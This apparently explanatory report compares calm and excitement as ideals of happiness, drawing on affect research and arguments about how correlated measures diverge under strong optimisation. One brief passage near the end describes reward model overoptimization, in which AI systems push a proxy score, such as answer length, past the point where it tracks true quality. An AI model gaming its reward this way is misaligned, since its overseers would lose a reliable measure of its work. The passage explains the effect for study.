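# Calm and excitement as ideals of happiness: where they agree and what each becomes at the extreme

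## What are the two ideals, and what does it mean to push one to an extreme?

Accounts of happiness in philosophy, religion and psychology tend to describe one of two ideals. In one, the happiest life is calm: little disturbs the person living it, and she does not long for what she lacks. In the other, the happiest life is exciting, full of thrills, new experiences and intense moments. In *How Happiness Affects Choice*, Mogilner, Aaker and Kamvar (2012) report from six studies that people sometimes use "happiness" to mean feeling excited and sometimes to mean feeling calm, and that their choices, such as between a calming and an exciting tea, follow whichever meaning they have in mind.

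People with different ideals of happiness can be neighbors or spouses without much trouble. It is less clear what they would still have in common if one of them could change feelings without limit.

### Two lives

In *Life in Three Dimensions*, the psychologist Shigehiro Oishi (2025) compares his father's life with his own. His father, Yoshi, has always lived in a small mountain town on the Japanese island of Kyushu. He left agricultural high school after a year to grow rice and tea, married at twenty-seven and had three children. He played neighbourhood softball into his fifties, went on the annual trips to the hot springs, and still has the close friends he made in elementary school.

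The son left for college in Tokyo eighteen days after his eighteenth birthday. He went to the United States on a scholarship, where he fell in love with a Korean student on Staten Island and then rode a bus from Maine to Boston every weekend to see her. He left Japan for good in 1993, married her, and moved through five American cities. He has not seen his elementary school friends in years.

Most people would probably call both men happy, but Oishi is more careful. He describes his own life as far more stressful than his father's and admits to envying his father some evenings. He calls the adventurous life "psychologically rich," which he distinguishes from both the happy life and the meaningful one. Neither man is a pure example of his ideal, since Yoshi's year includes a dance festival and his restless son has a long marriage and a steady profession.

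### Valence and arousal

Psychologists describe the feelings in such lives with two dimensions. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. Arousal is how activated or quiet it is, whether or not it is pleasant. Researchers plot the two at right angles, so that every feeling has a position on a plane. They call this plane the affect circumplex because the common feelings fall roughly in a circle.

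*There is no happiness in positive affect* (LaRowe, Bohlen and Williams, 2024) describes this circle in some detail. Excitement is pleasant and activated, calm is pleasant and quiet, and feeling dull or sluggish is unpleasant and quiet. Boredom, which the paper does not list, is presumably close to dullness. *The Emotional Anatomy of the Wuhan Lockdown* classes fear as unpleasant and activated. So each ideal has an unpleasant counterpart at the same level of arousal, something like boredom for calm and something like fear for excitement.

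Joy and contentment are harder to place on the arousal scale. Chim, Hogan and colleagues (2017), in *Valuing Calm Enhances Enjoyment of Calming (vs. Exciting) Amusement Park Rides*, put both in the middle, along with happiness. *Positive Affect and Cognitive Restoration* groups joy with excitement and contentment with relaxation. The disagreement is small, but it concerns some of the first words people use to describe how a good life feels, and those words do not seem to have a fixed level of arousal.

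On this map, high-arousal positive feeling means pleasant, activated states such as excitement, enthusiasm and elation. Low-arousal positive feeling means pleasant, quiet states such as calm, peacefulness and serenity.

The arithmetic that researchers use to score a day's mood shows how the two are related. In *Affective Sensitivity to Air Pollution (ASAP)*, participants rated 20 emotions every evening on a slider from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted the emotions into four groups: high-arousal positive (HAP), high-arousal negative (HAN), low-arousal positive (LAP) and low-arousal negative (LAN). They averaged each group and computed:

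arousal = (HAP + HAN) − (LAP + LAN)

valence = (HAP + LAP) − (HAN + LAN)

In an invented example, someone scores 80 for the exciting pleasures, 20 for the quiet ones and 10 for each negative group on one day. Her valence is 100 − 20 = 80 and her arousal is 90 − 30 = 60. If the two positive scores were swapped, her valence would still be 80, but her arousal would be −60. The two days differ only in arousal, so anyone who cares only about valence has no reason to prefer either.

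A rival to this symmetrical scheme, which LaRowe and colleagues trace to the psychologists David Watson and Auke Tellegen, rotates the axes by 45 degrees. One axis then runs from excited down to sluggish and the other from distressed down to relaxed. Watson and Tellegen came to think that the low ends of both axes mark the absence of a kind of activation rather than the presence of a feeling. On that reading, relaxation is mostly what remains when distress has gone. The distinction matters little to someone who is simply relaxing, but it could matter a great deal to someone trying to produce as much calm as possible, since there may be more than one way to bring about an absence of distress.

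### Wanting a feeling and having it

An ideal is a view about how one would like to feel, which is often not how one does feel. Psychologists who follow Jeanne Tsai, of Stanford University, call the feelings a person would like to have "ideal affect" and the feelings a person does have "actual affect." In an example from Chim and colleagues, wanting to feel calm on a Ferris wheel is ideal affect, and feeling calm on it is actual affect. The two are only loosely related. Across the cultural groups that Chim and colleagues cite, the correlations between them range from 0.07 to 0.53, where 0 would mean no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.

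What people feel and what they want to feel can also change separately. *Ideal affect in daily life* (Tsai, 2017) describes an experiment that randomly assigned people who had never meditated to eight weeks of either Buddhist-inspired meditation or improvisational theatre. Afterward, the meditators valued calm more than the theatre group did, but they did not feel calmer on average. So a person could bring her feelings closer to her ideal in at least two ways, by changing what she feels or by changing what she wants to feel, though the current tools for both are clumsy.

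### What "calm" can mean

So far "calm" has meant a quiet, pleasant feeling, like that of a warm bath, but the traditions that praise calm often use the word to mean something else.

One alternative is equanimity, an even attitude towards whatever one feels. Juneau, Pellerin and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability and validity of an equanimity questionnaire*, tried to measure it in 265 French adults, most of whom did not meditate. The answers separated into two parts. One was an even-minded state, measured by items such as "Whatever happens I remain serene". The other, which the researchers call hedonic independence, was a weaker link than usual between finding something pleasant and wanting it. People who scored higher on even-mindedness tended to be more emotionally stable, and those who scored higher on hedonic independence tended to have fewer addictive problems.

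Equanimity has no fixed place on the circumplex because it is a way of relating to any feeling, so a person could in principle be both equanimous and thrilled. In *Exploring tranquility*, Christoffersen, Škodlar and Henriksen (2022) explain that in *sati*, the Buddhist practice of mindfulness, thoughts and emotions may stay noisy while the practitioner notices them without clinging to the pleasant ones or pushing the unpleasant ones away.

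The remaining sense is the absence of craving. Gloor (2017) bases a theory of well-being on it in *Tranquilism*. Under this theory, a moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if she has no craving for it to change. A craving is a felt need for the present experience to be different. It may be a need for something absent, such as a cigarette, or a need to be rid of something present, such as a pinching shoe. Gloor separates cravings from preferences, which are a person's goals and persist even while she sleeps. For example, wanting a university degree is a preference, and a person can have it without feeling any need for her present experience to change.

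Excited states can also be free of craving. Gloor includes flow, the absorbed state people reach in stimulating work or video games, and intense pleasure for as long as it crowds out everything bothersome. By this standard, a teenager absorbed in a fast game has nothing missing from his experience, though his pulse is racing. But freedom from craving belongs to a single moment, while equanimity is a disposition that has to survive changes of fortune. The teenager may have no equanimity at all and get upset when his parents unplug the console.

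### What "excitement" can mean

"Excitement" is just as loose a term. Psychologists use it to mean high activation with pleasure, each measured on its own scale. A person might get that from riding the same roller coaster every afternoon, as long as they didn't tire of it.

Oishi's adventurous life is instead about novelty and the risk that comes with it. *A Psychologically Rich Life* defines such a life by its variety of interesting experiences that change a person's perspective. A slow walk through an unfamiliar city might count even if it barely raises the pulse, while a roller coaster ridden every day would soon stop counting. Oishi compares happiness to a batting average, which frequent small successes keep high, and richness to a career total of home runs, which can only grow. Someone trying to maximise an average would behave differently from someone trying to maximise a total. Treating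 novelty as the core of *happiness* also goes further than Oishi does, since he proposed richness because he thought happiness failed to cover it.

A person may also value peaks, which are rare, overwhelming moments. She need not want everyday life to be stimulating, and might accept a dull decade for one such hour.

The vocabularies of calm and excitement also begin to overlap in descriptions of peak experiences. *Samadhi*, the last of the eight limbs of classical yoga, comes after long and dedicated practice. Christoffersen and colleagues describe its stages as absorption, ecstasy and bliss, but also list it among experiences of tranquillity. It is rare and intense like a peak, yet still enough to resemble extreme calm. Whether the two ideals diverge at the extreme therefore depends on which kinds of calm and excitement are meant. Quiet pleasure and high activation exclude each other almost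 by definition, at least in the same moment, but freedom from craving and a peak might be the same experience described in two ways.

### Who holds them

The people usually listed as advocates of calm do not all want the same kind of calm. In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, written around 300 BCE, Epicurus says that people do everything for the sake of being free from pain and fear, and that whoever reaches this state needs no further pleasure. The Stoics, as Christoffersen and colleagues read them, held that virtue is the only good and that peace of mind results from it, so a Stoic has no reason to pursue calm by just any means. Buddhists cultivate equanimity as part of a path to the end of suffering. Tranquilists, who accept Gloor's theory, judge experiences by craving alone, though Gloor allows that things other than experience may also matter.

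The ideal of excitement has ancient and modern defenders. The Cyrenaics, a Greek school that traced its origins to Socrates' companion Aristippus, prized the bodily pleasure of the present moment. Callicles, a character in Plato's dialogue *Gorgias*, holds that a person should let his appetites grow as large as possible and have the means to satisfy them. Modern advocates of peak experience take the phrase from the American psychologist Abraham Maslow, who used it for rare moments of the highest happiness.

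### A ladder of power over feeling

To push an ideal to an extreme is to judge a very wide range of options, including options no one has lived through, by that ideal alone. This report calls this strong optimisation. A retired couple who want nothing but peace and have three cottages to choose from are not doing it, because they apply a single standard but only to a narrow range of options.

The range widens by degrees, starting with the choice of a holiday. In Mogilner and colleagues' example, someone who thinks of happiness as calm leans towards the beach, and someone who thinks of it as excitement leans towards an adventure trip. Both will also eat, sleep, talk to their companions and come home. Many other people have taken the same trips and can describe them.

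A career commits a person for decades rather than a fortnight. Yoshi's work on his farm is very different from his son's at a university, and neither man could easily have changed careers at fifty. But whichever ideal people hold, their careers still have to bring in money and fit around a family, so most working lives end up nearer the middle.

A drug changes how a person feels without changing their circumstances. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Tsai predicted that ideal affect would help explain which substances people use, as well as their leisure and their taste in art. With a drug, someone who wants calm or a thrill can get more of it for an evening than any holiday offers. The body limits this effect because people adapt quickly to whatever gives them pleasure, as Gloor remarks, and a dose that worked in spring may do little by autumn.

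Redesigning a mind would remove that limit. A designer could choose how readily the mind adapts, tires or gets bored, and how aroused it is. Even in existing minds, some links that look fixed may be less so. Gloor cites pain asymbolia, a condition in which people report feeling pain but are not bothered by it. Nobody has yet had a mind built for unbroken serenity or unbroken elation. Asking such a mind whether it was happy would settle little, because the designer would also have chosen what it approves of.

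At the highest level, someone designs a whole population, deciding how many minds there will be and of what kinds. The standard people use to choose between beaches and mountains is now used to choose between whole worlds. At lower levels, anyone pursuing an ideal has to compromise with people who already exist and want other things, but the designer can decide whether anyone's wishes count.

No one can do either of these last two things, but they test what each ideal would require if nothing limited its pursuit. People learned the word "happy" near the bottom of the ladder, from lives like Yoshi's and his son's. A concept that is clear there may have several incompatible extensions further up, which the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls model splintering. Do the two ideals agree low on the ladder and separate higher up? If they separate, is the difference one of taste, as between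 tea and coffee, or would people who hold each ideal consider the other's best world a failure?

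## Do the two ideals recommend the same things in ordinary life?

Both ideals recommend getting rid of a toothache and having some friends, since these probably make it easier to relax and easier to get excited about things. But almost everyone wants these things, so they are a weak test of whether the two ideals agree. A stronger test is whether people who want a lot of excitement also want a lot of calm, and whether people who want different mixtures of the two still make the same choices. Psychologists have good data on what people want and patchier data on what they choose.

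### Do people who want excitement also want calm?

Most of the data come from research that builds on a 2006 paper by Jeanne Tsai, Brian Knutson and Helene Fung. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the 2006 results. Tsai, Knutson and Fung expected European Americans to value excitement because American culture encourages people to influence others and change their surroundings, which takes energy. They expected East Asians to value calm because East Asian cultures encourage people to adjust to others, which is easier for someone who pauses and pays attention.

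As expected, European Americans valued excited states more, and calm states less, than East Asian Americans did in one study and Hong Kong Chinese did in another. The groups did not differ significantly in how excited or calm they actually felt. Chinese Americans fitted this pattern less well. They valued excitement as much as European Americans did, and valued calm more than either European Americans or Hong Kong Chinese. Valuing both so highly is odd if the two ideals are rivals.

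For the 2025 paper, Tsai and colleagues asked research teams for participants' individual answers, whereas most meta-analyses average published results. They gathered data on 31,034 people from 124 data sets, some of them unpublished. Most participants had filled in the Affect Valuation Index, a questionnaire on which people rate from 1 to 5 how much they have various feelings in a typical week and how much they would ideally like to have them. The answers for "excited", "enthusiastic" and "elated" make up the score for high-arousal positive feeling, and those for "calm", "peaceful" and "relaxed" make up the score for low-arousal positive feeling. The sample is very large but does not represent people in general, since more than half of the participants lived in the United States, most were university students and their average age was 26.

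The correlations between the two scores are below. Those for the separate groups come from the *Supplemental Materials for A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation*.

| Raw correlation between high- and low-arousal positive feeling | Feelings people have | Feelings people want |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| European Americans | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| East Asian Americans | 0.31 | 0.33 |
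| East Asians | 0.24 | 0.35 |

All of these correlations are positive, so in every group, people who want more excitement than average tend to want more calm as well. Both wants also correlate with wanting to feel "happy", "content" and "satisfied", at 0.51 for excitement and 0.61 for calm. But the correlation of 0.40 between wanting excitement and wanting calm is modest. The two wants share only about 16 percent of their variation (0.40 squared), so plenty of people want a lot of one and not much of the other.

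Another explanation for part of the pattern is that some people give high numbers to everything. Suppose three people rate how much they want to feel excited, calm and sluggish. Ann answers 5, 4 and 3, Ben answers 3, 2 and 1, and Cleo answers 2, 3 and 1. Ann has the highest score for both excitement and calm, and the correlation between those two scores across the three people is about 0.65. But each of Ann's answers is simply two points higher than Ben's. If we subtract each person's own average from their answers, Ann and Ben both get +1, 0 and −1, while Cleo gets 0, +1 and −1, and the correlation between excitement and calm becomes −1.

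Psychologists call this kind of correction ipsatising. Tsai and colleagues subtracted each person's average across all the feelings on the list from that person's ratings, then divided by the spread of those ratings. This removes the effect of a habit of ticking high numbers, but if Ann truly wants more of every feeling than Ben does, it removes that difference too.

Ipsatised scores are also biased towards showing conflict between the ideals. Each person's scores must sum to zero, so when one goes up, others must come down. If there are *k* scores and they all vary equally, their average correlation has to be −1/(*k* − 1). That is −1 for two scores and about −0.14 for eight, the number of kinds of feeling on the questionnaire. A negative correlation between ipsatised scores could therefore result from the arithmetic alone. Tsai and colleagues used ipsatised scores to compare the averages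 of cultural groups but raw scores for correlations, because ipsatising can constrain how much the scores vary.

The published figures still allow a rough estimate of how much of the 0.40 comes from a habit of giving high numbers. Tsai and colleagues report correlations and standard deviations for all eight kinds of feeling, which are enough to calculate the effect of subtracting each person's average. This lowers the correlation between wanting excitement and wanting calm from 0.40 to about 0.30, and the correlation between feeling excited and feeling calm from 0.33 to about 0.23. Dividing by each person's spread as well would probably lower both figures further, but that requires the individual answers. The link therefore seems to reflect more than a habit of giving high numbers, but its exact size is uncertain.

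I think the main limitation of using these numbers to show agreement is easier to see from the rating scale.

On that scale, 3 means "half the time" or a moderate amount, and 4 means "most of the time". On average, participants wanted excitement at 3.54 and calm at 3.95. If the ratings are shares of a week, they wanted to be excited for more than half of it and calm for most of it, which is impossible for anyone who cannot be both at once. Participants may have been rating intensity rather than time, but either way they could give both feelings a 5 without having to choose between them.

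A poll can introduce a trade-off by making people choose between calm and excitement. Gallup's World Poll did this by asking whether people prefer a calm life or an exciting one, a question the World Happiness Report discussed in 2022. A forced choice shows which way someone leans, but it can exaggerate disagreement. Two people who both want plenty of calm and excitement, but lean slightly in opposite directions, are recorded as disagreeing completely.

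### How far apart are cultures?

The cultural difference over excitement has held up, but it is small. In the combined data, European Americans valued excited states more than East Asians did by 0.32 standard deviations, with East Asian Americans in between. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen European American would value excitement more than a randomly chosen East Asian about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the groups did not differ.

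In the combined data, European Americans valued calm slightly more than East Asians did, by 0.15 standard deviations, which is the reverse of the 2006 result. This reversal is less certain than the finding on excitement, because it is absent from the data sets that Tsai's own team collected and is not statistically significant without adjusting for how calm people actually feel.

The averages within each group are perhaps more surprising than the gaps between them. All three groups gave calm a higher raw rating than excitement:

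- European Americans: 4.04 for calm and 3.65 for excitement
- East Asian Americans: 4.11 and 3.61
- East Asians: 3.84 and 3.37

So even the group with the strongest taste for excitement did not, on average, want it more than calm.

European Americans' wish for calm also seems to have grown, by about 0.009 points a year, or roughly 0.18 points over two decades on the five-point scale. The evidence is thin, since the test of whether the three groups changed differently just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053). Tsai and colleagues suggest that terrorism, financial crises, political polarisation and social media may have made calm more attractive, or that more people have come across meditation, but they could not test either idea. Over the same years the wish for excitement stayed flat in all three groups, so if European Americans did come to want more calm, they did not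 come to want less excitement. The data come from different people in different years, though, so they cannot show whether any one person's wishes changed.

Differences within a cultural group can be larger than the differences between groups. South Koreans valued excitement 0.85 standard deviations more than Japanese participants did, over twice the gap between European Americans and East Asians, although the South Korean sample was only a few hundred people. The wish for excitement also fell by about 0.006 points per year of age. A forty-year age gap therefore goes with a difference of about a quarter of a point, only slightly less than the raw gap of about 0.3 points between European Americans and East Asians.

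### Does feeling better mean feeling more excited?

People may want both calm and excitement and still be unable to get them in the same way. Whether they can depends on how arousal changes as feelings become more pleasant. If greater pleasure always came with greater arousal, anyone trying to feel better would tend towards excitement, and calm could never be more than mildly pleasant. If pleasure were always the release of tension, as Freud thought, they would tend towards calm.

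In *The Relation Between Valence and Arousal in Subjective Experience* (2013), Kuppens, Tuerlinckx and colleagues collected six proposals about how valence, the pleasantness of a feeling, relates to arousal. The first is that the two are independent. The second and third are that arousal rises steadily or falls steadily as feelings become more pleasant. The fourth is a V shape, in which arousal is lowest when people feel neither good nor bad and rises as they feel better or worse. The fifth is a lopsided version of the V. In the sixth, pleasantness depends on arousal and is highest when arousal is moderate.

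Kuppens and colleagues tested these against eight data sets, each with between 80 and 1,417 participants. Some participants had reacted to things like pictures in a laboratory, and others had reported their feelings in daily life. On average, the two dimensions had a weak V-shaped relation, but individuals varied so much that the researchers doubted that any fixed law connects them. One person may feel livelier in a good mood than in a neutral one, while her husband feels quieter.

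Culture seemed at first to explain some of this variation. A follow-up by Kuppens, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, *The Relation Between Valence and Arousal in Subjective Experience Varies With Personality and Culture*, covered five more societies. The V was steepest in Canada and Spain, shallower in Japan and Korea, and almost flat in Hong Kong. This pattern may not mean that strong feelings are more arousing in the West.

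A much wider study makes that conclusion hard to defend. In *On the relationship between valence and arousal in samples across the globe*, Yik, Mues and colleagues (2023) asked 8,590 students in 33 societies to recall their clearest moment from the day before and rate how they had felt. With all the samples pooled, arousal rose as feelings became more pleasant but did not rise as they became more unpleasant, which fits neither independence nor a symmetrical V. The connection was strongest in an East Asian sample, Beijing, where valence accounted for 43 percent of the variation in arousal, compared with 5 percent in Finland.

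Studies of pictures find a stronger link between pleasantness and arousal. In the *Nencki Affective Picture System* study, raters in Europe and Iran scored the same photographs. Among the photographs they found positive, the more pleasant ones tended to be more arousing, with correlations of 0.74 for Europeans and 0.43 for Iranians. But these correlations compare pictures rather than people, so they leave out the large individual differences that Kuppens and colleagues found. They also cover only reactions to photographs, which are a small part of ordinary life.

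Pleasant moments do seem to involve higher arousal on average. Some of this may come from the methods, since people asked to recall the clearest moment of yesterday are more likely to pick a goal in a football match than an hour with a book. Even in Beijing, more than half of the variation in arousal was unrelated to how pleasant the moment was. Someone who wants a better week can usually find either a quiet or a lively way to have one.

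### What people with either ideal want, and where they part

People agree most about which feelings they want to be rid of. On a scale where 1 means "not at all", participants in the meta-analysis rated how fearful, lonely and sad they wanted to feel at 1.47, 1.51 and 1.52 on average. Their ratings of how they actually felt were higher, at 2.09, 2.39 and 2.24 in the same order. People who wanted more excitement tended to want less loneliness and sadness, and so did people who wanted more calm.

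Loneliness is the clearest case where the two ideals agree. The questionnaire groups it with sadness and unhappiness, and people who felt more of these felt less calm (a correlation of −0.28) and less excitement (−0.23). A lonely man who makes a friend could expect to feel a little more of both, even if they only do quiet things together.

Poverty looks similar. People who placed themselves higher on the social and economic scale reported more excited feelings and more calm ones. This does not prove that money causes either, but it probably has some effect, since it can pay for climbing trips and reduce worry about the rent. The questionnaire did not cover physical pain, but severe pain, such as that from a kidney stone, clearly keeps people from enjoying either a nap or a party.

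The two ideals agree only partly about fear. The questionnaire groups fear with nervousness and hostility. People who felt calmer felt noticeably less of this group (−0.32), but people who felt more excitement felt only slightly less of it (−0.05). That makes sense if some excitement involves fear. People with either ideal would like to be free of dread they did not choose, such as fear of a landlord, but someone who loves thrills may want to keep a little fear that she chooses, such as the fear she feels when climbing a cliff.

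Health, money, company and safety are useful for almost any kind of life, which is probably why people with different ideals agree about them. For example, a couple can agree for months about saving for a holiday and start to argue only when they have to choose one.

Most of the known disagreements are of this second kind, about how to use what one has. For example, Mogilner and colleagues studied choices between teas, and Chim and colleagues found that people who value calm get more out of calming amusement park rides. Tsai and colleagues cite studies that connect the feelings people want with the products they buy, the doctors they choose, the people they befriend and the leaders they pick for their organisations.

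What people say they want does not always predict these choices. In experiments where participants decided how much money to entrust to a partner, East Asians gave more to calm partners than to excited or neutral ones. European Americans gave equally to calm and excited partners, even though they had rated calm above excitement. Tsai and colleagues think this may be because excitement is still widespread in American media, from children's storybooks to leaders' official photographs. If so, the questionnaire may overstate how much European Americans have moved towards calm in practice.

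Most of these disagreements cause little trouble. Two friends can order different teas, and one can read on a bench while the other queues for the roller coaster. Choosing a leader is harder because a firm has only one chief executive, and employees who wanted a calm one have to work for whoever gets the job.

People with different ideals also define happiness and well-being differently, and they may have to choose one definition together. If a school or government measures happiness by asking how enthusiastic people feel, someone like Oishi's father could score badly even though he is content with his life. The son might do worse if it asks how peaceful they feel. Each could reasonably complain that the survey had measured the wrong thing.

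The two ideals therefore agree on quite a lot in everyday life. A government could spend decades reducing illness, loneliness and poverty without knowing which ideal its citizens hold. When people disagree, they usually want different amounts of calm and excitement, and few reject either entirely. But everyone in these studies got tired, had a limited budget and had to get along with other people, so some of the agreement may come from those limits rather than from the ideals. A correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 among such people is also weak evidence about the most extreme options, because the best option by one standard can differ from the best by the other even when the two usually agree.

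## Why would two ideals that agree at first come apart later?

The correlations in Tsai and colleagues' data are across people, but to see where each ideal leads at the extreme, it helps to compare possible lives instead. Imagine a list of every life someone could choose, each scored by both the calm ideal and the excitement ideal. Suppose the two scores correlate at 0.6 among ordinary lives, so that a life that does well by one ideal usually does fairly well by the other. What would someone who loves excitement think of the life with the highest calm score?

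How someone whose ideal is excitement would judge the calmest life depends on why scores on the two ideals correlate. She might consider it excellent, though not the best, or worse than most ordinary lives. Or she might have no settled view of it, because nothing she learned about happiness prepared her for a life like that.

### Imperfect correlation

The explanation that assumes the least is that the two ideals are imperfectly correlated. *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014), a post on the forum LessWrong, begins with examples from sport. Tall men tend to be better at basketball, and the average NBA player is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, but many thousands of taller American men do not play in the NBA. Fast serves help in tennis, but the players with the fastest serves on record were not the best players of their time.

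One possible reason is that too much of a good quality can be a drawback, as when a very tall player is less agile. Lewis guesses that such trade-offs are common but doubts that they explain every case, because the pattern appears almost everywhere. For example, the tallest people aren't the heaviest. His own explanation is geometric. On a graph of two correlated measures, the points usually form a leaning ellipse. Its upper end is round, so the point furthest to the right is not the highest. A stronger correlation makes the ellipse thinner but leaves its end round.

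He also gives a toy example in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are unrelated to each other. If ten people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence and about 500 are 3 above, the most conscientious of the ten will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, and the most conscientious of the 500 about 3 above. Adding the two traits gives about 5.5 for the richest of the ten and 6 for the richest of the 500. So the richest person is probably not one of the ten most intelligent, even though more intelligence always adds to wealth in this example.

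The same reasoning gives exact figures for calm and excitement if the two scores are jointly normal, which roughly means that they follow bell curves and have a straight-line relation. Let both scores count standard deviations from the average, and let *r* be their correlation. Then:

expected excitement score = *r* × calm score

The actual excitement score varies around that expectation with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²), which is 0.8 when *r* is 0.6. A life with a calm score of *x* then has an expected excitement score of 0.6*x*. To score *x* on excitement too, it must exceed the expected score by 0.4*x*, which is 0.5*x* standard deviations.

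| Calm score | Expected excitement score | Chance that the excitement score is at least as high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 31% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 7% |
| 5 | 3.0 | 0.6% |

The calmest life is therefore very unlikely to also be the most exciting one. But someone who loves excitement would probably still rate it highly. Its expected excitement score is 3, which is higher than the scores of about 99.9 percent of ordinary lives, and the chance that it is less exciting than average is only about 1 in 11,000.

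Lewis gives a similar figure, saying that someone 4 standard deviations above average on one measure should be about 2 above average on the other if the "R-square" is 0.5. This is correct only if 0.5 is the correlation. R-square is the share of variation that two measures have in common, and an R-square of 0.5 means a correlation of about 0.71. That would give 2.8 rather than 2, though the mistake does not affect his argument.

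He also points out that the gap between the two scores grows in proportion to the calm score, from 0.4 in the top row of the table to 2 in the bottom row. If the same relation somehow held at 50 standard deviations, the expected excitement score would be 30, which is better than anything in ordinary life but 20 below the calm score. So even this mild kind of divergence could leave someone far short of the best life available by her own standard.

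Still, Lewis thinks the practical consequences are limited. A person choosing among charities should still pick the one with the highest estimate, even though it is probably not the best, because she has no better guide. Likewise, someone who loved excitement but could measure only calm should choose the calmest life available. This advice is strange, and it is good only if the relation between calm and excitement scores holds far beyond the lives people have experienced.

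It also requires extreme scores to be as rare as they are in a bell curve. Heights roughly follow such a curve, and nobody is ten times as tall as the average person. Wealth has what statisticians call a heavy tail, with some people thousands of times richer than average.

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of pushing a measure very high depends on how heavy the tail is in the discrepancy between the measure and the goal behind it. Pushing the measure that high may be useless for the goal, which they call the weak form of the law, or harmful to it, which they call the strong form.

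Earlier formal work assumed for simplicity that the goal and the discrepancy were independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They find that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when the goal and the discrepancy both have light tails, but they also give an example with a heavy-tailed discrepancy in which over-optimisation occurs.

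In that work's terms, the calm score can be the measure and the excitement score the goal. Among holidays, the differences between the two scores probably have light tails, because no cottage is thousands of times quieter than another. Redesigned minds could differ far more from ordinary ones. If a few of them had enormous calm scores for reasons unrelated to anything that makes life exciting, someone who loves excitement could infer very little from the top calm score about what she would get.

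### When the shared part runs out

Two ideals that favor opposite directions on one quality can also have a correlation of 0.6, as long as something they agree about varies more. In an example with invented numbers, let *t* be trouble, such as the illness, poverty and loneliness that can spoil both a quiet evening and a party, and let *a* be arousal. Both are measured in points above or below the ordinary average. They are independent, with standard deviations of 2 for trouble and 1 for arousal.

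calm score = −*t* − *a*

excitement score = −*t* + *a*

People with either ideal lower a life's score by the same amount for trouble, but each extra point of arousal lowers the calm score by one and raises the excitement score by one. The variance of each score is 4 + 1 = 5, and the covariance between them is 4 − 1 = 3. The correlation between the scores is therefore 3/5, or 0.6, the same as before.

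If someone powerful removes all the trouble that anyone can remove, every remaining option has the same *t*, and the options differ only in *a*. Whatever raises one score then lowers the other by the same amount, so the correlation between them is −1.

A reader of *Why the tails come apart* noticed a similar pattern in the SAT, a test for admission to American universities. Students who do well in mathematics tend to do well in the verbal part too. Within a single university, though, the two scores correlate negatively, because universities tend to select students with about the same total. If everyone has the same total, anyone with a higher mathematics score must have a lower verbal score. In the invented example, the calm and excitement scores always add up to −2*t*, so when trouble is the same everywhere, the total is too, and a higher score on one means a lower score on the other.

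The change may not be visible in ordinary data. For example, if trouble and arousal follow bell curves and trouble cannot fall more than 4 points (two standard deviations) below average, this limit rules out only about 2 percent of the lives that would otherwise be on the list. It lowers the correlation from 0.6 to about 0.56. The next table gives both scores in standard deviations, using the same unit with and without the limit.

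| Calm score | Expected excitement score if trouble can always fall further | Expected excitement score if trouble has a minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 3.0 | −1.6 |

At a calm score of 1, the two columns match to one decimal place, so a researcher who studied fairly ordinary lives could hardly tell which column described them. By the excitement ideal, a life with a calm score of 5 is either better than nearly every ordinary life or worse than about 94 percent of them, depending on the column.

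This result depends on several assumptions, including that arousal can keep changing long after there is no trouble left. If arousal could fall only 2 points below average, the calmest possible life would score 6 points for calm and 2 for excitement, which is still better than most ordinary lives by either standard.

Another assumption is that nobody ever has enough calm or excitement. A person whose ideal is a quiet life might want arousal a little below average and no lower. Once she had that and was free of trouble, she would have no reason to seek more calm, and the two scores would stop moving apart.

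The example also makes the two ideals exact opposites on arousal, although people who want more excitement than average tend to want more calm as well. And it fits only one sense of "calm". If calm means freedom from craving, as in Gloor's theory, it may not depend on arousal at all. The calm score could then be −*t*, with craving as part of the trouble. Once the trouble had gone, every level of arousal would have the same calm score, so someone who loved excitement could choose as much as she liked without lowering it.

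Finally, the two ideals might disagree about what counts as trouble, as with a climber's fear. They would then agree on less from the beginning and could start to conflict before all the trouble was gone.

Relations between measures often fail outside the range in which people checked them. Researchers call this extremal Goodhart when it happens because optimisation pushes a measure beyond that range. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, compares it to extrapolation. Estimating a value far beyond two known points is usually riskier than estimating one between them. The paper contrasts extremal Goodhart with regressional Goodhart, which comes from imperfect correlation alone and is easier to allow for. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

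Basketball has examples of both. Imperfect correlation is enough to explain why a 7-foot man might be a good player but not a great one. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, reached 8 feet 11 inches. He needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his feet, which nobody could have predicted by studying players between 6 and 7 feet.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports a comparable effect with reward models, which are programs that score an AI system's answers. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. A system that optimises for its score will then keep writing longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping. In the experiments, heavy optimisation eventually lowered scores on the study's stand-in for true quality, and the paper suggests that this was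 mainly due to extremal Goodhart. These results show that a useful measure can become misleading when it is optimised heavily, but they are about text, so they cannot show that calm or excitement behaves in the same way.

### When "happy" itself splits

So far we have assumed that every life has a definite score by each ideal, even a life that nobody has lived. But people learned the word "happy" from particular lives, and those may not settle what the word means for other lives.

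The blogger Scott Alexander builds on Lewis's post to make this argument in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018). He notes that which countries rank as happiest depends on the survey question. Scandinavian countries come first when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they report how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries when they rate how meaningful their lives are.

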